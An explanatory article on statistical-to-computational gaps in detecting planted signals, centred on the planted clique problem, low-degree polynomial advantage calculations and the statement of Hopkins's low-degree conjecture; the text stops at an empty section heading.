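# Statistical-to-computational gaps in detecting planted signals, and the low-degree conjecture

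## What is a statistical-to-computational gap?

In many statistical problems, a pattern hidden in noisy data can be detected in principle once its signal is strong enough, but the known fast algorithms need a stronger signal. The distance between these two thresholds is called a statistical-to-computational gap. Within the gap, every known detection method takes an impractical amount of time. Problems with such gaps include finding communities in networks and finding structure in high-dimensional measurements.

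Nobody can yet prove that no fast algorithm works in these gaps. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins stated the low-degree conjecture, that for a broad class of problems fast detection is impossible wherever low-degree polynomials fail. These polynomials are sums of terms that each multiply together only a few entries of the data. Counterexamples from 2025 and 2026 showed that the general statement is false, but its predictions still match the best known algorithms for many natural problems.

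### Testing for a hidden signal

Statistically, detecting a planted signal means testing between two hypotheses about how the data arose. Under the null distribution Q, the data are pure noise, and under the planted distribution P, they also contain a hidden signal. A test is a rule that labels the data "null" or "planted".

A test makes a type I error, or false alarm, when it answers "planted" on data from Q, and a type II error, or miss, when it answers "null" on data from P. Avoiding just one kind of error is trivial, since a test that always answers "planted" never misses a signal. The useful quantity is therefore the sum of the two error probabilities, which equals 1 for any test that ignores the data.

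In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) defines two standards of success. Strong detection requires the sum of the test's error probabilities to go to zero as the problem grows. Weak detection only requires the sum to stay below 1 by some fixed margin, so that the test does better than guessing. In *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019) consider only strong detection, because in high-dimensional problems it usually goes together with being able to estimate the signal, while weak detection is often trivial.

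The tester knows both distributions and the size or strength of the signal, but not its position, which must be random. If the position were fixed, a test with that position built in would easily succeed.

### Polynomial time and growth notation

These statements concern a sequence of problems whose size, n, grows without limit. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about n^c steps for some constant c. By convention, theorists count polynomial-time algorithms as fast and all others as slow. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps would be impractical when n is one million, but polynomial-time algorithms for natural problems tend to have small exponents.

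A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n^(log₂ n), grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. For n = 1,000,000, an algorithm that runs in n² steps takes 10^12 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. An algorithm that runs in n^(log₂ n) steps takes about 10^120.

A few symbols describe how one quantity grows relative to another:

- f = O(g): f is at most a constant multiple of g once n is large.
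- f = Ω(g): f is at least a constant multiple of g.
- f = Θ(g): both hold, so f and g grow at the same rate.
- f = o(g), or f ≪ g: the ratio f/g goes to zero. f = ω(g), or f ≫ g, is the reverse.

Papers in this literature often use ≪ loosely, and it may hide logarithmic factors. "With high probability" means with probability tending to 1.

### The planted clique problem

The standard example is planted clique. Under Q, the data are a random graph on n vertices in which each pair of vertices has an edge independently with probability 1/2. Under P, k vertices chosen at random also receive every missing edge among themselves, so they form a clique, a group in which every pair has an edge. The task is to decide from a single graph which distribution it came from.

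Random graphs contain cliques by accident, and the size of these accidental cliques sets the statistical threshold. There are at most n^s groups of s vertices, and a given group has all its s(s−1)/2 edges with probability 2^(−s(s−1)/2). The expected number of cliques of size s is therefore at most 2^(s·(log₂ n − (s−1)/2)), which falls towards zero once s passes about 2 log₂ n. For n = 1,000,000, this leading-order estimate is about 40. The exact expected counts for that n are about 130 cliques of 33 vertices and far less than one of 34, so the largest accidental clique usually has 33 vertices.

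When k is at least (2+ε) log₂ n, for any fixed ε > 0, exhaustive search achieves strong detection. It looks for a clique of size (2+ε) log₂ n and answers "planted" if there is one. Finding a piece of the planted clique is enough, so the size searched for need not grow with k. *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) contrasts this method, which runs in time n^O(log n) for every k above the threshold, with a search over all groups of k vertices, which takes far longer when k is large. With a million vertices, the faster method still has to check around 10^192 groups of 40.

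When k is below (2−ε) log₂ n, no test achieves strong detection, however long it runs. For example, a random graph on a million vertices contains about 10^44 cliques of 20 vertices, so planting one more changes almost nothing.

The known polynomial-time methods need much larger cliques, of order √n, which is 1,000 for a million vertices. The simplest method is to count edges. The random graph has about 2.5 × 10^11 edges, with a standard deviation of about 350,000. Planting a clique adds about k²/4 more, since about half of its pairs already had an edge. A clique of 5,000 vertices adds 6.25 million edges, nearly 18 standard deviations, so testing whether the count exceeds a threshold almost always gives the right answer. A clique of 1,000 adds 250,000, or 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is enough for weak detection but not for strong. A clique of 100 adds only 2,500, which is too few to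 detect by counting edges.

Looking at individual vertices runs into the same barrier. Each vertex has about 500,000 edges, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 edges. That increase is one standard deviation, too small to stand out among a million vertices.

Spectral methods do somewhat better. They use the eigenvalues of a matrix that has +1 for each edge of the graph and −1 for each missing edge. For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is close to 2√n, or 2,000 here. Planting a clique with k above √n raises it to about k + n/k, which for k = 1,500 is about 2,170, clearly above the noise value. When k is below √n, the largest eigenvalue stays close to 2√n.

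An algorithm can find cliques with a smaller constant in front of √n if it runs for longer. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov pointed out in 1998 that it can guess a few vertices and keep only the vertices that have edges to all of them. If the guesses are in the clique, the rest of the clique remains, while each guess removes about half of the other vertices, which makes the clique easier to find. A random vertex is in a clique of order √n with probability about 1/√n, so making two guesses halves the smallest clique size the algorithm can find and multiplies the running time by about n. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, improved this trade-off by counting small tree-like patterns in the graph and using fast matrix multiplication. The table gives their exponents for randomised algorithms. The exponents describe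 the limit of large n, so the third column only puts the constants on a familiar scale.

| Clique size | Running time, Kunisky and Mao | Size for n = 1,000,000 | Running time, earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 √n | n^2.00 | 607 | n^2.00 |
| 0.332 √n | n^2.37 | 332 | n^3.00 |
| 0.152 √n | n^3.25 | 152 | n^4.00 |
| 0.076 √n | n^4.20 | 76 | n^5.00 |

A polynomial-time algorithm can thus find a clique whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, though the exponent rises as the fraction shrinks. As n grows, a clique of n^0.4 vertices becomes an ever smaller fraction of √n, so the number of guesses would have to grow with log n and the running time would no longer be polynomial. After decades of work, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for k = o(√n).

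These results divide the possible clique sizes into three regimes. Detection is impossible below about 2 log₂ n. It is easy from the order of √n upwards, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The sizes in between are the hard regime, which runs from about 40 to about 1,000 in a graph of a million vertices. More generally, Kunisky and colleagues describe a problem as having a statistical threshold and a computational threshold, with a gap when the computational threshold is strictly larger.

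Proofs support the labels "impossible" and "easy", but "hard" means only that no fast algorithm is known. The planted clique conjecture is the stronger claim that none exists for planted clique. In Kunisky and Mao's version, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection when k ≤ n^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Researchers have relied on the conjecture heavily. For example, *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) assumes that planted clique is hard and derives the hardness of another statistical problem from this. Planted clique can be solved in quasi-polynomial time even in its hard regime, while Wein notes that many other problems appear to need time exponential in a power of n.

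### Why NP-hardness does not settle the question

Finding large cliques is a textbook example of a hard problem in complexity theory. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Finding large cliques is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether every such problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. Most researchers believe the answer is no, that is, P ≠ NP.

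NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for finding the largest clique fails on some graphs. But a test for a planted clique only has to succeed on most graphs drawn from the distributions P and Q, and the graphs on which it fails may be so contrived that random sampling almost never produces them. This happens in the easy regime, where counting edges detects a planted clique of 5,000 vertices in a graph of a million, even though the general clique problem is NP-hard.

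*On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs* (Agrimonti, Bressan and d'Orsi, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which the graph is arbitrary and only the position of the planted clique is random. The clique contains a constant fraction c of the n vertices. As long as no vertex of the original graph has edges to nearly all the others, the paper's algorithm finds a clique of size proportional to n in almost linear time. In the worst case, where the clique's position is also arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique of size proportional to n if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P ≠ NP. OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Podcast about the Topic*, so the worst-case result now depends only on P ≠ NP.

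Nobody knows how to derive the hardness of planted clique, or of similar random problems, from the assumption that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, however, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the largest clique in any graph, and so detect a planted one all the way down to the statistical threshold. An unconditional proof that the hard regime is hard would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is well beyond current techniques.

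Worst-case and average-case hardness are partly linked for the planted clique problem. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most versions of the planted clique conjecture are equivalent, though not that any of them is true. One of these is a worst-case version about finding cliques in every incompressible graph, meaning a graph with no description much shorter than the list of its edges. The equivalence also covers tests with small and large probabilities of success, so for this problem the choice between weak and strong detection matters less than the definitions suggest.

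The evidence for hardness is therefore indirect. Researchers prove that particular families of algorithms, such as low-degree polynomials, fail throughout the hard regime.

### Detection, recovery and refutation

Detection is one of several tasks in a planted problem. Recovery means finding the signal itself, which in planted clique is the set of k clique vertices. Refutation concerns graphs with no planted signal, and the task is to prove that a given graph contains no clique of size k. A refutation algorithm may give no answer, but it must never certify a false claim, and it must succeed on most graphs drawn from Q.

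One example of refutation uses the largest eigenvalue of the graph's ±1 matrix, which is at least k − 1 if the graph contains a clique of size k. Computing a largest eigenvalue of 2,000 for a random graph on a million vertices therefore proves that the graph has no clique larger than 2,001. The largest clique has about 33 vertices, but this method cannot certify a bound close to that.

In planted clique, an algorithm for recovery or refutation also gives a test for detection. With a recovery algorithm, we can check whether the vertices it returns form a clique of size k, which a graph from Q almost never contains once k is above the statistical threshold. With a refutation algorithm, we can answer "null" whenever it produces a certificate, since a graph with a planted clique can never receive one. So if detection is hard, recovery and refutation are too.

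Detecting a planted signal can be easier than recovering it. In planted clique, the known thresholds for the two tasks are both of order √n. They differ in Wein's example, the planted dense subgraph problem, where the hidden group has more edges than its surroundings but need not be fully connected. Suppose a graph has a million vertices, and each pair is joined with probability 0.501 inside a hidden group of 60,000 and 0.5 elsewhere. The group adds about 1.8 million edges in total, which is five standard deviations, so counting edges reveals that a group is present. But each member gains only about 60 edges, against a standard deviation of 500, which is far too little to identify the members by their degrees. No known polynomial-time algorithm recovers the group in this range.

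Hopkins's conjecture is about detection, and detection is the task considered from here on.

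## How is the power of low-degree polynomials measured?

Any polynomial of the data can be turned into a test by declaring a signal present when the polynomial's value exceeds a threshold. The test works well if the polynomial's average under P is far from its average under Q, relative to how much its value fluctuates. Researchers measure the power of all polynomials up to a given degree by the largest such relative gap, which they can calculate by hand for many planted problems.

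### Counting edges and triangles

For each pair of vertices i and j in a graph, let x_ij equal +1 if the pair has an edge and −1 if it does not. Under Q in the planted clique problem, the x_ij are independent fair coin flips, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number of edges equals half the number of pairs plus half the sum of all the x_ij. This is a polynomial of degree 1, because each term contains at most one x_ij.

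A triangle involves three pairs of vertices, so the triangle count has degree 3. The ordinary triangle count mostly repeats the information in the edge count, since a graph with more edges tends to have more triangles. The signed triangle count avoids this by summing the product x_ij · x_jl · x_il over all triples of vertices i, j and l. Under Q, each product has mean 0. Under P, the product is always +1 for a triple inside the clique, but it still has mean 0 for every other triple, because at least one of the triple's pairs is decided by a coin flip.

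The mean of the signed triangle count under P is therefore the number of triples in the clique, about k³/6. Its standard deviation under Q is the square root of the number of triples in the whole graph, about √(n³/6), so the clique shifts the count by about (k/√n)³/√6 standard deviations. The same calculation for the edge count gives (k/√n)²/√2. In a graph of a million vertices, a clique of 5,000 shifts the signed triangle count by 51 standard deviations and the edge count by 18. A clique of 100 shifts the signed triangle count by 0.0004 standard deviations and the edge count by 0.007.

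Other patterns also have signed counts, such as the tree-like patterns that Kunisky and Mao use. They note that an earlier message-passing algorithm for planted clique essentially computes a polynomial whose terms correspond to trees. A polynomial of degree D in the entries of the adjacency matrix of a graph with n vertices has at most about n^(2D) terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time for any fixed D.

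### The likelihood ratio and the second-moment argument

With unlimited computation, the best test computes the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the data under P divided by their probability under Q, and answers "planted" whenever L exceeds 1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test minimizes the sum of the two error probabilities.

*A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) shows that, for planted clique, L is the number of cliques of size k in the graph divided by the average number of such cliques under Q. For k = 33 and a million vertices, that average is about 130, so a graph with 260 such cliques has L of about 2, meaning it is about twice as likely under P as under Q. Computing L this way requires counting every clique of size k, which is why the best test is so slow.

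The norm of L, written ‖L‖, is the square root of the average of L² under Q. Since the average of L under Q is always 1, ‖L‖² equals 1 plus the variance of L under Q. If ‖L‖ is near 1, L is close to 1 on most data from Q, so the data carry little information about which distribution produced them.

The second-moment argument turns this into a proof that detection is impossible. Let A be the set of data on which some test answers "planted". The probability of A under P equals the average under Q of L times the indicator of A, which is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square roots of the average squares, so

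P(A) ≤ ‖L‖ · √Q(A).

Suppose ‖L‖ = 2 and the test raises a false alarm once in 10,000 cases, so Q(A) = 0.0001. Then P(A) is at most 2 × 0.01, so the test finds at most 2% of the planted signals. If ‖L‖ stays bounded as the problem grows, any test whose false alarm probability tends to 0 must miss almost every signal, so strong detection is impossible. If ‖L‖ tends to 1, even weak detection is impossible, because the sum of the error probabilities is at least 1 − ½√(‖L‖² − 1).

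### The low-degree advantage

The low-degree method applies the same idea to polynomials only. Write E_P[f] and E_Q[f] for the averages of f under P and Q. The low-degree advantage Adv_D is the largest value of

(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / (standard deviation of f under Q)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. If Adv_D is zero, every such polynomial has the same mean under both distributions.

To calculate Adv_D for graphs, let S be any set of vertex pairs and let x_S be the product of the entries x_ij over the pairs in S. If S consists of the three sides of a triangle, x_S is one term of the signed triangle count. If S is empty, x_S is 1. These products have two convenient properties under Q:

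- The square of x_S is always 1.
- For two different sets S and T, the average of x_S · x_T is 0. Pairs that lie in both sets cancel, since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1, and at least one independent coin flip remains.

A family of functions with these properties is orthonormal. Every polynomial of degree at most D is a sum of terms c_S · x_S, where c_S is a number and S contains at most D pairs. Because the family is orthonormal, the variance of this polynomial under Q is the sum of c_S² over the non-empty sets S. The difference between its means under P and Q is the sum of c_S · E_P[x_S] over the same sets.

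Finding the best polynomial now means choosing the coefficients c_S to make the gap as large as possible while the squares c_S² add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes each c_S proportional to E_P[x_S], and the result is

Adv_D² = sum of (E_P[x_S])² over all sets S of between 1 and D pairs.

The best polynomial therefore weights each pattern in proportion to how much the signal shifts it. The coefficient of x_S in the likelihood ratio L is E_Q[L · x_S], which equals E_P[x_S], so deleting every term of degree above D from L − 1 leaves a multiple of this polynomial. The truncated function is the projection of L − 1 onto polynomials of degree at most D, and Adv_D is its norm. Once D reaches the total number of pairs, the truncation removes nothing, and Adv_D² equals ‖L‖² − 1.

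Papers differ in whether they subtract 1 from L before projecting it. Kunisky and colleagues project L itself, so their sum includes the empty set, which contributes exactly 1. Their squared norm is Adv_D² + 1, so when it tends to 1, the advantage as defined here tends to 0. The choice does not affect whether the quantity stays bounded.

The formula works for any product null, with a suitable replacement for x_ij. If each edge appears with probability q instead of 1/2, the replacement is the edge indicator minus q, divided by its standard deviation √(q(1−q)). For Gaussian noise, the replacements are the orthonormal Hermite polynomials. When the entries are dependent under the null distribution, Adv_D is still defined, but there is usually no simple orthonormal family for calculating it. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) constructs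 nearly orthonormal polynomials on random graphs and uses them to prove lower bounds for problems of this kind.

### The planted clique calculation

For planted clique, the only quantity left to compute is the mean of x_S under P. Given the clique's position, each pair inside it has x_ij = +1, and each remaining pair is a fair coin flip. The mean of x_S is therefore 1 if the clique contains every vertex that S touches, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the random position gives the mean under P, which is the probability that the clique contains all these vertices.

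If each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, this probability is exactly (k/n)^v, where v is the number of vertices that S touches. If the clique has exactly k vertices, the probability is slightly smaller. The first version gives

Adv_D² = sum of (k/n)^(2v) over all sets S of between 1 and D pairs,

and for a clique of exactly k vertices the sum is an upper bound.

Each of the about n²/2 pairs of vertices contributes (k/n)⁴, so single edges together contribute k⁴/(2n²). For a million vertices, this is 0.00005 when k = 100 and 5,000 when k = 10,000. The square roots, 0.007 and 71, are the shifts in the edge count in standard deviations.

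More generally, a pattern on v vertices has a constant times n^v copies, which together contribute a constant times (k²/n)^v. The table gives the contributions of the smallest patterns in a graph of a million vertices.

| Pattern | Degree | Contribution to Adv_D² | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | (k²/n)²/2 | 5 × 10^−5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Two edges sharing a vertex | 2 | (k²/n)³/2 | 5 × 10^−7 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
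| Triangle | 3 | (k²/n)³/6 | 2 × 10^−7 | 0.17 | 170,000 |
| Two separate edges | 2 | (k²/n)⁴/8 | 1 × 10^−9 | 0.13 | 13 million |
| Path or star of three edges | 3 | 2(k²/n)⁴/3 | 7 × 10^−9 | 0.67 | 67 million |

Patterns on more vertices contribute less when k is below √n, where the single edge dominates, and more when k is above √n. At k = √n, many patterns contribute similar amounts, so a good test for cliques of that size has to combine many of them.

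For a fixed degree D there are finitely many patterns, so if k = n^(1/2−ε), every contribution goes to zero and so does the advantage. The conjecture, however, needs a degree slightly above log n, and the number of patterns then grows with n. Patterns on v vertices with at most D edges number at most 2^(v²/2), which is a good bound for small v, and at most v^(2D), which is better for large v. Since k²/n = n^(−2ε), the patterns on v vertices contribute at most

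(2^(v/2) · n^(−2ε))^v and at most (v^(2D/v) · n^(−2ε))^v.

A pattern with D edges touches at most 2D vertices, so v is at most 2D. For v up to 2√D, the factor 2^(v/2) is at most 2^√D. For v between 2√D and 2D, the factor v^(2D/v) is at most (2D)^√D. Both factors grow more slowly than any power of n if D grows more slowly than (log n / log log n)². The contributions then form a geometric series whose ratio goes to zero, and the advantage vanishes. This is a version of Mao's argument, and Hopkins's thesis contains an earlier form of the calculation.

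The degree limit cannot rise much further. The number of s-vertex cliques is a polynomial of degree s(s−1)/2. If s is slightly above 2 log₂ n, this number is almost always zero under Q and very large under P, so the advantage is huge once D reaches about 2(log₂ n)². For a million vertices and s = 40, the degree is 780. This polynomial corresponds to the exhaustive search that solves planted clique in quasi-polynomial time.

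With no degree limit, the sum also gives the statistical threshold. If the clique has exactly k vertices, patterns on more than k vertices have mean zero, and each set of v ≤ k vertices has at most 2^(kv/2) patterns. Together, the patterns on v vertices contribute at most (k² · 2^(k/2)/n)^v. When k ≤ (2−ε) log₂ n, the factor 2^(k/2) is at most n^(1−ε/2), so the sum goes to zero. By the second-moment argument, no test of any kind achieves even weak detection.

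Between the two thresholds, the degree limit makes a very large difference. The probability that two independent random cliques both contain all the vertices of S is the square of the probability that one does. So ‖L‖² is the average number of edge sets, counting the empty one, that fit inside the overlap of two independent random cliques. An overlap of w vertices contains 2^(w(w−1)/2) such sets.

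With k = 100 and n = 1,000,000 again, two random cliques share 0.01 vertices on average. They are identical with probability about 10^−442, in which case their overlap contains about 10^1490 edge sets, so ‖L‖² is at least about 10^1048. With a degree limit of 3, only sets of at most three edges count. Identical cliques share about 2 × 10^10 of these, which is negligible after multiplying by 10^−442. The squared advantage at degree 3 is about 0.00005, almost all of it from single edges.

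The clique calculation also covers other hidden patterns. Huleihel (2022), in *Inferring Hidden Structures in Random Graphs*, plants an arbitrary graph on k vertices, replacing whatever edges those vertices had among themselves. One example is a star, in which a central vertex is joined to all the others and there are no other edges. When the background edge probability is 1/2, each entry inside the planted group is a fixed +1 or −1 for a given position, so the mean of x_S lies between −(k/n)^v and (k/n)^v. The clique's upper bound on the squared advantage therefore holds for every such pattern. Huleihel proves a similar bound for background edge probabilities that are close to constant. The edge-count test also works for a star, but it looks for a shortage of edges instead of an excess, because a planted star has about k²/4 fewer edges than expected by chance.

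### Strong separation

A large advantage does not guarantee a good test, because it does not account for how much the polynomial fluctuates under P. *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a stricter condition. A polynomial strongly separates P and Q if the gap between its means under the two distributions grows without limit relative to its standard deviation under each. It weakly separates them if the gap is at least a fixed multiple of both standard deviations.

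Strong separation implies strong detection by Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². If the threshold is halfway between the two means, an error requires the polynomial to differ from its mean by at least half the gap. For a clique of 5,000 in a graph of a million vertices, half the gap in the edge count is 8.8 standard deviations under Q. The standard deviation is slightly smaller under P because the edges inside the clique do not vary. Each error probability is therefore at most 1/78, or about 1.3%, and both go to zero when k ≫ √n. The true probabilities are far smaller because the edge counts are close to normally distributed.

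A bounded advantage rules out strong separation. If a polynomial of degree at most D strongly separates P and Q, the gap between its means, divided by its standard deviation under Q, grows without limit. Adv_D is at least as large as this ratio, so it grows without limit too. Similarly, an advantage that goes to zero rules out weak separation. For cliques of size n^(1/2−ε), the planted clique calculation therefore rules out even weak separation by polynomials of degree somewhat above log n.

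### When rare events inflate the advantage

The converse is false, because rare events can make the advantage diverge even when detection is hard or impossible. Suppose that under P the graph is complete with probability 1/√n and is otherwise an ordinary random graph, as under Q. No test can do much better than guessing, since the distributions differ only in one case out of √n. With a million vertices, that is one case in 1,000, yet the complete graph has so many extra edges that the mean edge count under P exceeds the mean under Q by about 700 standard deviations, measured under Q. The edge count still does not strongly separate the distributions, because the same rare event gives it a huge standard deviation under P. The advantage does not reflect this because it uses only the standard deviation under Q.

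Dhawan, Mao and Wein (2023) met this difficulty in a natural problem in *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials*. Each pair of vertices within a hidden group of about n^γ vertices has an edge with probability n^(−α), and every other pair has an edge with a lower probability, n^(−β). When γ is below 1/2, the best known polynomial-time algorithm needs α < βγ.

In a graph of a million vertices with γ = 0.3, α = 0.25 and β = 0.8, the group has about 63 members, and a pair has an edge with probability 3.2% inside the group and 0.0016% elsewhere. Since α is slightly above βγ = 0.24, the problem lies just inside the hard regime. A test with unlimited computation can still succeed by searching for the densest group of the right size, which works when α < γ.

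The advantage in this example is nevertheless large because of five-vertex cliques. Edges are so rare under Q that each has a standardised value of about 250, so the product over a clique's ten edges is about 10^24. These cliques contribute about 8,000 to the squared advantage at degree 10, and this contribution grows in proportion to n. But the probability that the hidden group contains a five-vertex clique is only about 7 in a billion, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A test that relies on finding such a clique therefore almost always misses the signal.

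This can be fixed by conditioning on the rare event not happening. Let P′ be the planted distribution P conditioned on an event that has probability tending to 1 under P. Any test that achieves strong detection between P and Q also achieves it between P′ and Q, because the discarded cases have vanishing probability. So it is enough to show that distinguishing P′ from Q is hard.

The corresponding rule for polynomials is that if the advantage between P′ and Q stays bounded, no polynomial of degree at most D strongly separates P from Q. *Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (2022), a paper about finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples, proves this. Discarding an unlikely event moves a polynomial's mean by only a small fraction of its standard deviation under P. If the polynomial strongly separates P from Q, the gap between its means under P and Q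 is much larger than that standard deviation, so nearly all of the gap remains when P′ replaces P. The advantage between P′ and Q would then have to diverge.

Dhawan and colleagues discard planted graphs whose hidden group contains an unusually dense piece. The group contains about n^(γl − αm) copies of a pattern with l vertices and m edges, and this number goes to zero once m/l exceeds γ/α. In the example the limit is 1.2 edges per vertex, while a five-vertex clique has 2. With the cutoff slightly above this limit, they prove that the advantage goes to zero whenever γ < 1/2 and α > βγ, for every degree up to n^(o(1)). When α < βγ, a polynomial of fixed degree that counts copies of a suitable pattern strongly separates the distributions. The corrected calculation thus agrees exactly with the best known algorithm. Bandeira and colleagues also needed a conditional calculation for sparse linear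 regression, where a response depends on only a few of many variables.

Choosing the event takes some judgement, and a diverging advantage may only mean that nobody has found the right event yet. To show that polynomials succeed, a proof must also bound the variance under P.

### Thresholding without separation

A bounded advantage rules out strong separation by a low-degree polynomial. It does not rule out every test that compares such a polynomial with a threshold, because a test's outcome depends only on which side of the threshold the value falls, while separation depends on means and standard deviations.

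Suppose the data consist of a single number Y. Under P, Y always equals 1. Under Q, Y equals 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and is otherwise 0. Y has mean 1 under both, so every polynomial of degree 1 also has the same mean under both, and Adv_1 is zero. But a test that answers "planted" whenever Y exceeds 1/2 never misses a signal and has a false alarm rate of only 1 in 1,000. In this example, the degree-2 polynomial Y(1,000 − Y) distinguishes P from Q, since it is always 999 under P and 0 under Q.

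Polynomials of independent coin flips can have similar rare spikes. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₁₀) has degree 10 and equals 1,024 when all ten flips are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 32 even though it is almost always 0. The degree limits the size of such spikes, because for a polynomial f of degree D in fair coin flips, the average of f⁴ is at most 9^D times the square of the average of f². For fixed D, the variance therefore cannot come entirely from events whose probability goes to 0 as n grows. When D is log n, however, 9^D is about n^2.2, so the bound allows spikes with probability as small as a power of 1/n.

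A bounded advantage at a higher degree does rule out some threshold tests. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree D, and |f| is almost always below 1 under Q and usually above 2 under P. For any whole number j, f^(2j) is then almost always below 1 under Q but usually above 4^j under P. If the exceptions under Q are rare enough, they barely affect the standard deviation, and the advantage at degree 2jD is at least of order 4^j. An advantage that stays bounded as j grows therefore rules out such an f. This argument requires the exceptions to have a probability that is exponentially small in the degree, so it doesn't apply to tests whose false-alarm probability goes to zero more slowly.

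Mao notes that one can also prove lower bounds directly on the error probabilities of low-degree polynomials, though the formulation is more complicated. A claim that low-degree polynomials fail at a problem usually means only that no such polynomial strongly separates P from Q.

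## What exactly does the low-degree conjecture say?

The conjecture grew out of research on sum-of-squares, a family of optimization algorithms that get slower as they get more powerful. In 2016, Boaz Barak, Samuel Hopkins and four co-authors proved nearly optimal limits on how small a planted clique these algorithms can handle. According to Kunisky and colleagues, the researchers noticed that such proofs usually worked when a simple condition held, namely that the low-degree advantage stayed bounded.

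In 2017, Hopkins and David Steurer studied that condition in its own right and applied it to community detection, the task of finding groups in a network from its links. The condition changed from true to false at the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the signal strength that researchers already believed to be the computational threshold. Hopkins stated a precise conjecture based on this pattern in his 2018 thesis.

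### The statement

Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, states the conjecture for graphs before disproving it. Suppose that:

- under Q, each pair of vertices has an edge independently with probability 1/2
- P is unchanged when the vertices are renamed at random
- for some constant c > 0 and some degree D of at least (log n)^(1+c), the advantage Adv_D stays bounded as n grows.

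Then, for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection between Q and the noisy version of P. The noisy version independently keeps each pair's status with probability 1 − ε and otherwise resets it with a fresh coin flip.

Hopkins's own wording is more general. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) reproduces it in full. The data have one entry for each group of k items out of n, so k = 1 gives a list, k = 2 a graph and k = 3 an array with an entry for every triple. The entries may take finitely many values or be real numbers, and the null distribution Q may be any product distribution.

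The conjecture concerns strong detection only, because a bounded advantage is compatible with weak detection.

The bound on the advantage applies to P before the noise, but it also holds after the noise. A product x_S keeps its value if none of its entries is resampled, and otherwise averages zero. Noise therefore multiplies the mean of x_S by (1 − ε)^|S|, where |S| is the number of entries in S. With ε = 0.01, a product of 10 entries keeps 90% of its mean, while a product of 1,000 entries keeps 0.004%. This is one reason to expect low-degree products to matter most in noisy data.

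### What the conditions are meant to exclude

Independent null entries ensure that pure noise has no structure. If the entries depend on one another, the null and planted distributions can both be highly structured and differ only in a detail that low-degree polynomials miss. Independence also makes the advantage much easier to calculate.

Relabelling invariance excludes algorithms that rely on particular entries having known roles, such as a few special rows of a matrix. Holmgren and Wein showed that the conjecture fails without this condition. They used an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings so different from one another that a decoder can correct some wrong bits in a string. In a random string from their code, any set of fewer than n/30 bits behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so the advantage is zero up to that degree. But a fast decoder can correct errors in up to n/60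 of the bits, so a test can use it to check whether the data lie close to a string in the code, and answer "planted" if they do. Coin flips almost never lie that close.

The decoder needs each bit in its proper place. Shuffling a list of bits destroys the order and leaves only the number of ones, but renaming the vertices of a graph destroys much less. Specifying an ordering of a million vertices takes about 18 million bits, while a graph on them has about 500 billion entries, so the graph can hold a great deal of structure that renaming cannot destroy.

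Many data sets consist of n samples in d dimensions, and the condition doesn't fit them as stated because samples and coordinates aren't interchangeable. The natural generalization is to permute the samples and the coordinates separately.

Constant noise rules out algorithms that depend on exact algebraic relations, such as Gaussian elimination and lattice methods. These algorithms can solve some problems that low-degree polynomials cannot, but they fail when a small fraction of the data is wrong. The conjecture covers every fixed noise rate, so one fast test that works on such a problem with 0.1% noise would refute it.

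Strictly speaking, the conjecture predicts only that a noisy version of planted clique is hard. With resampling at rate 0.2, for example, each pair in the planted group has an edge with probability 0.9 instead of 1. A test for the noisy version would also solve the original, since anyone can add the noise before running the test, but a test for the original may not solve the noisy version.

Resampling noise is too weak for real-valued data because it leaves most entries untouched, and a single real number has enough digits to encode a large block of data. Holmgren and Wein used this to refute the real-valued form of the conjecture in 2020. In their example, each number encodes a symbol of a codeword together with its position, so shuffling the numbers loses no information, and a decoder corrects the resampled ones.

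They proposed a different noise for Gaussian data, which replaces every entry x by √(1−δ)·x + √δ·y, where y is fresh Gaussian noise. Many standard problems satisfy the noise condition automatically. If the data are a signal of strength λ plus Gaussian noise, this replacement gives the same problem with strength √(1−δ)·λ. Any problem with signal strength below a threshold is therefore the noisy version of one with a slightly larger strength that is still below the threshold.

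### Why the degree is logarithmic

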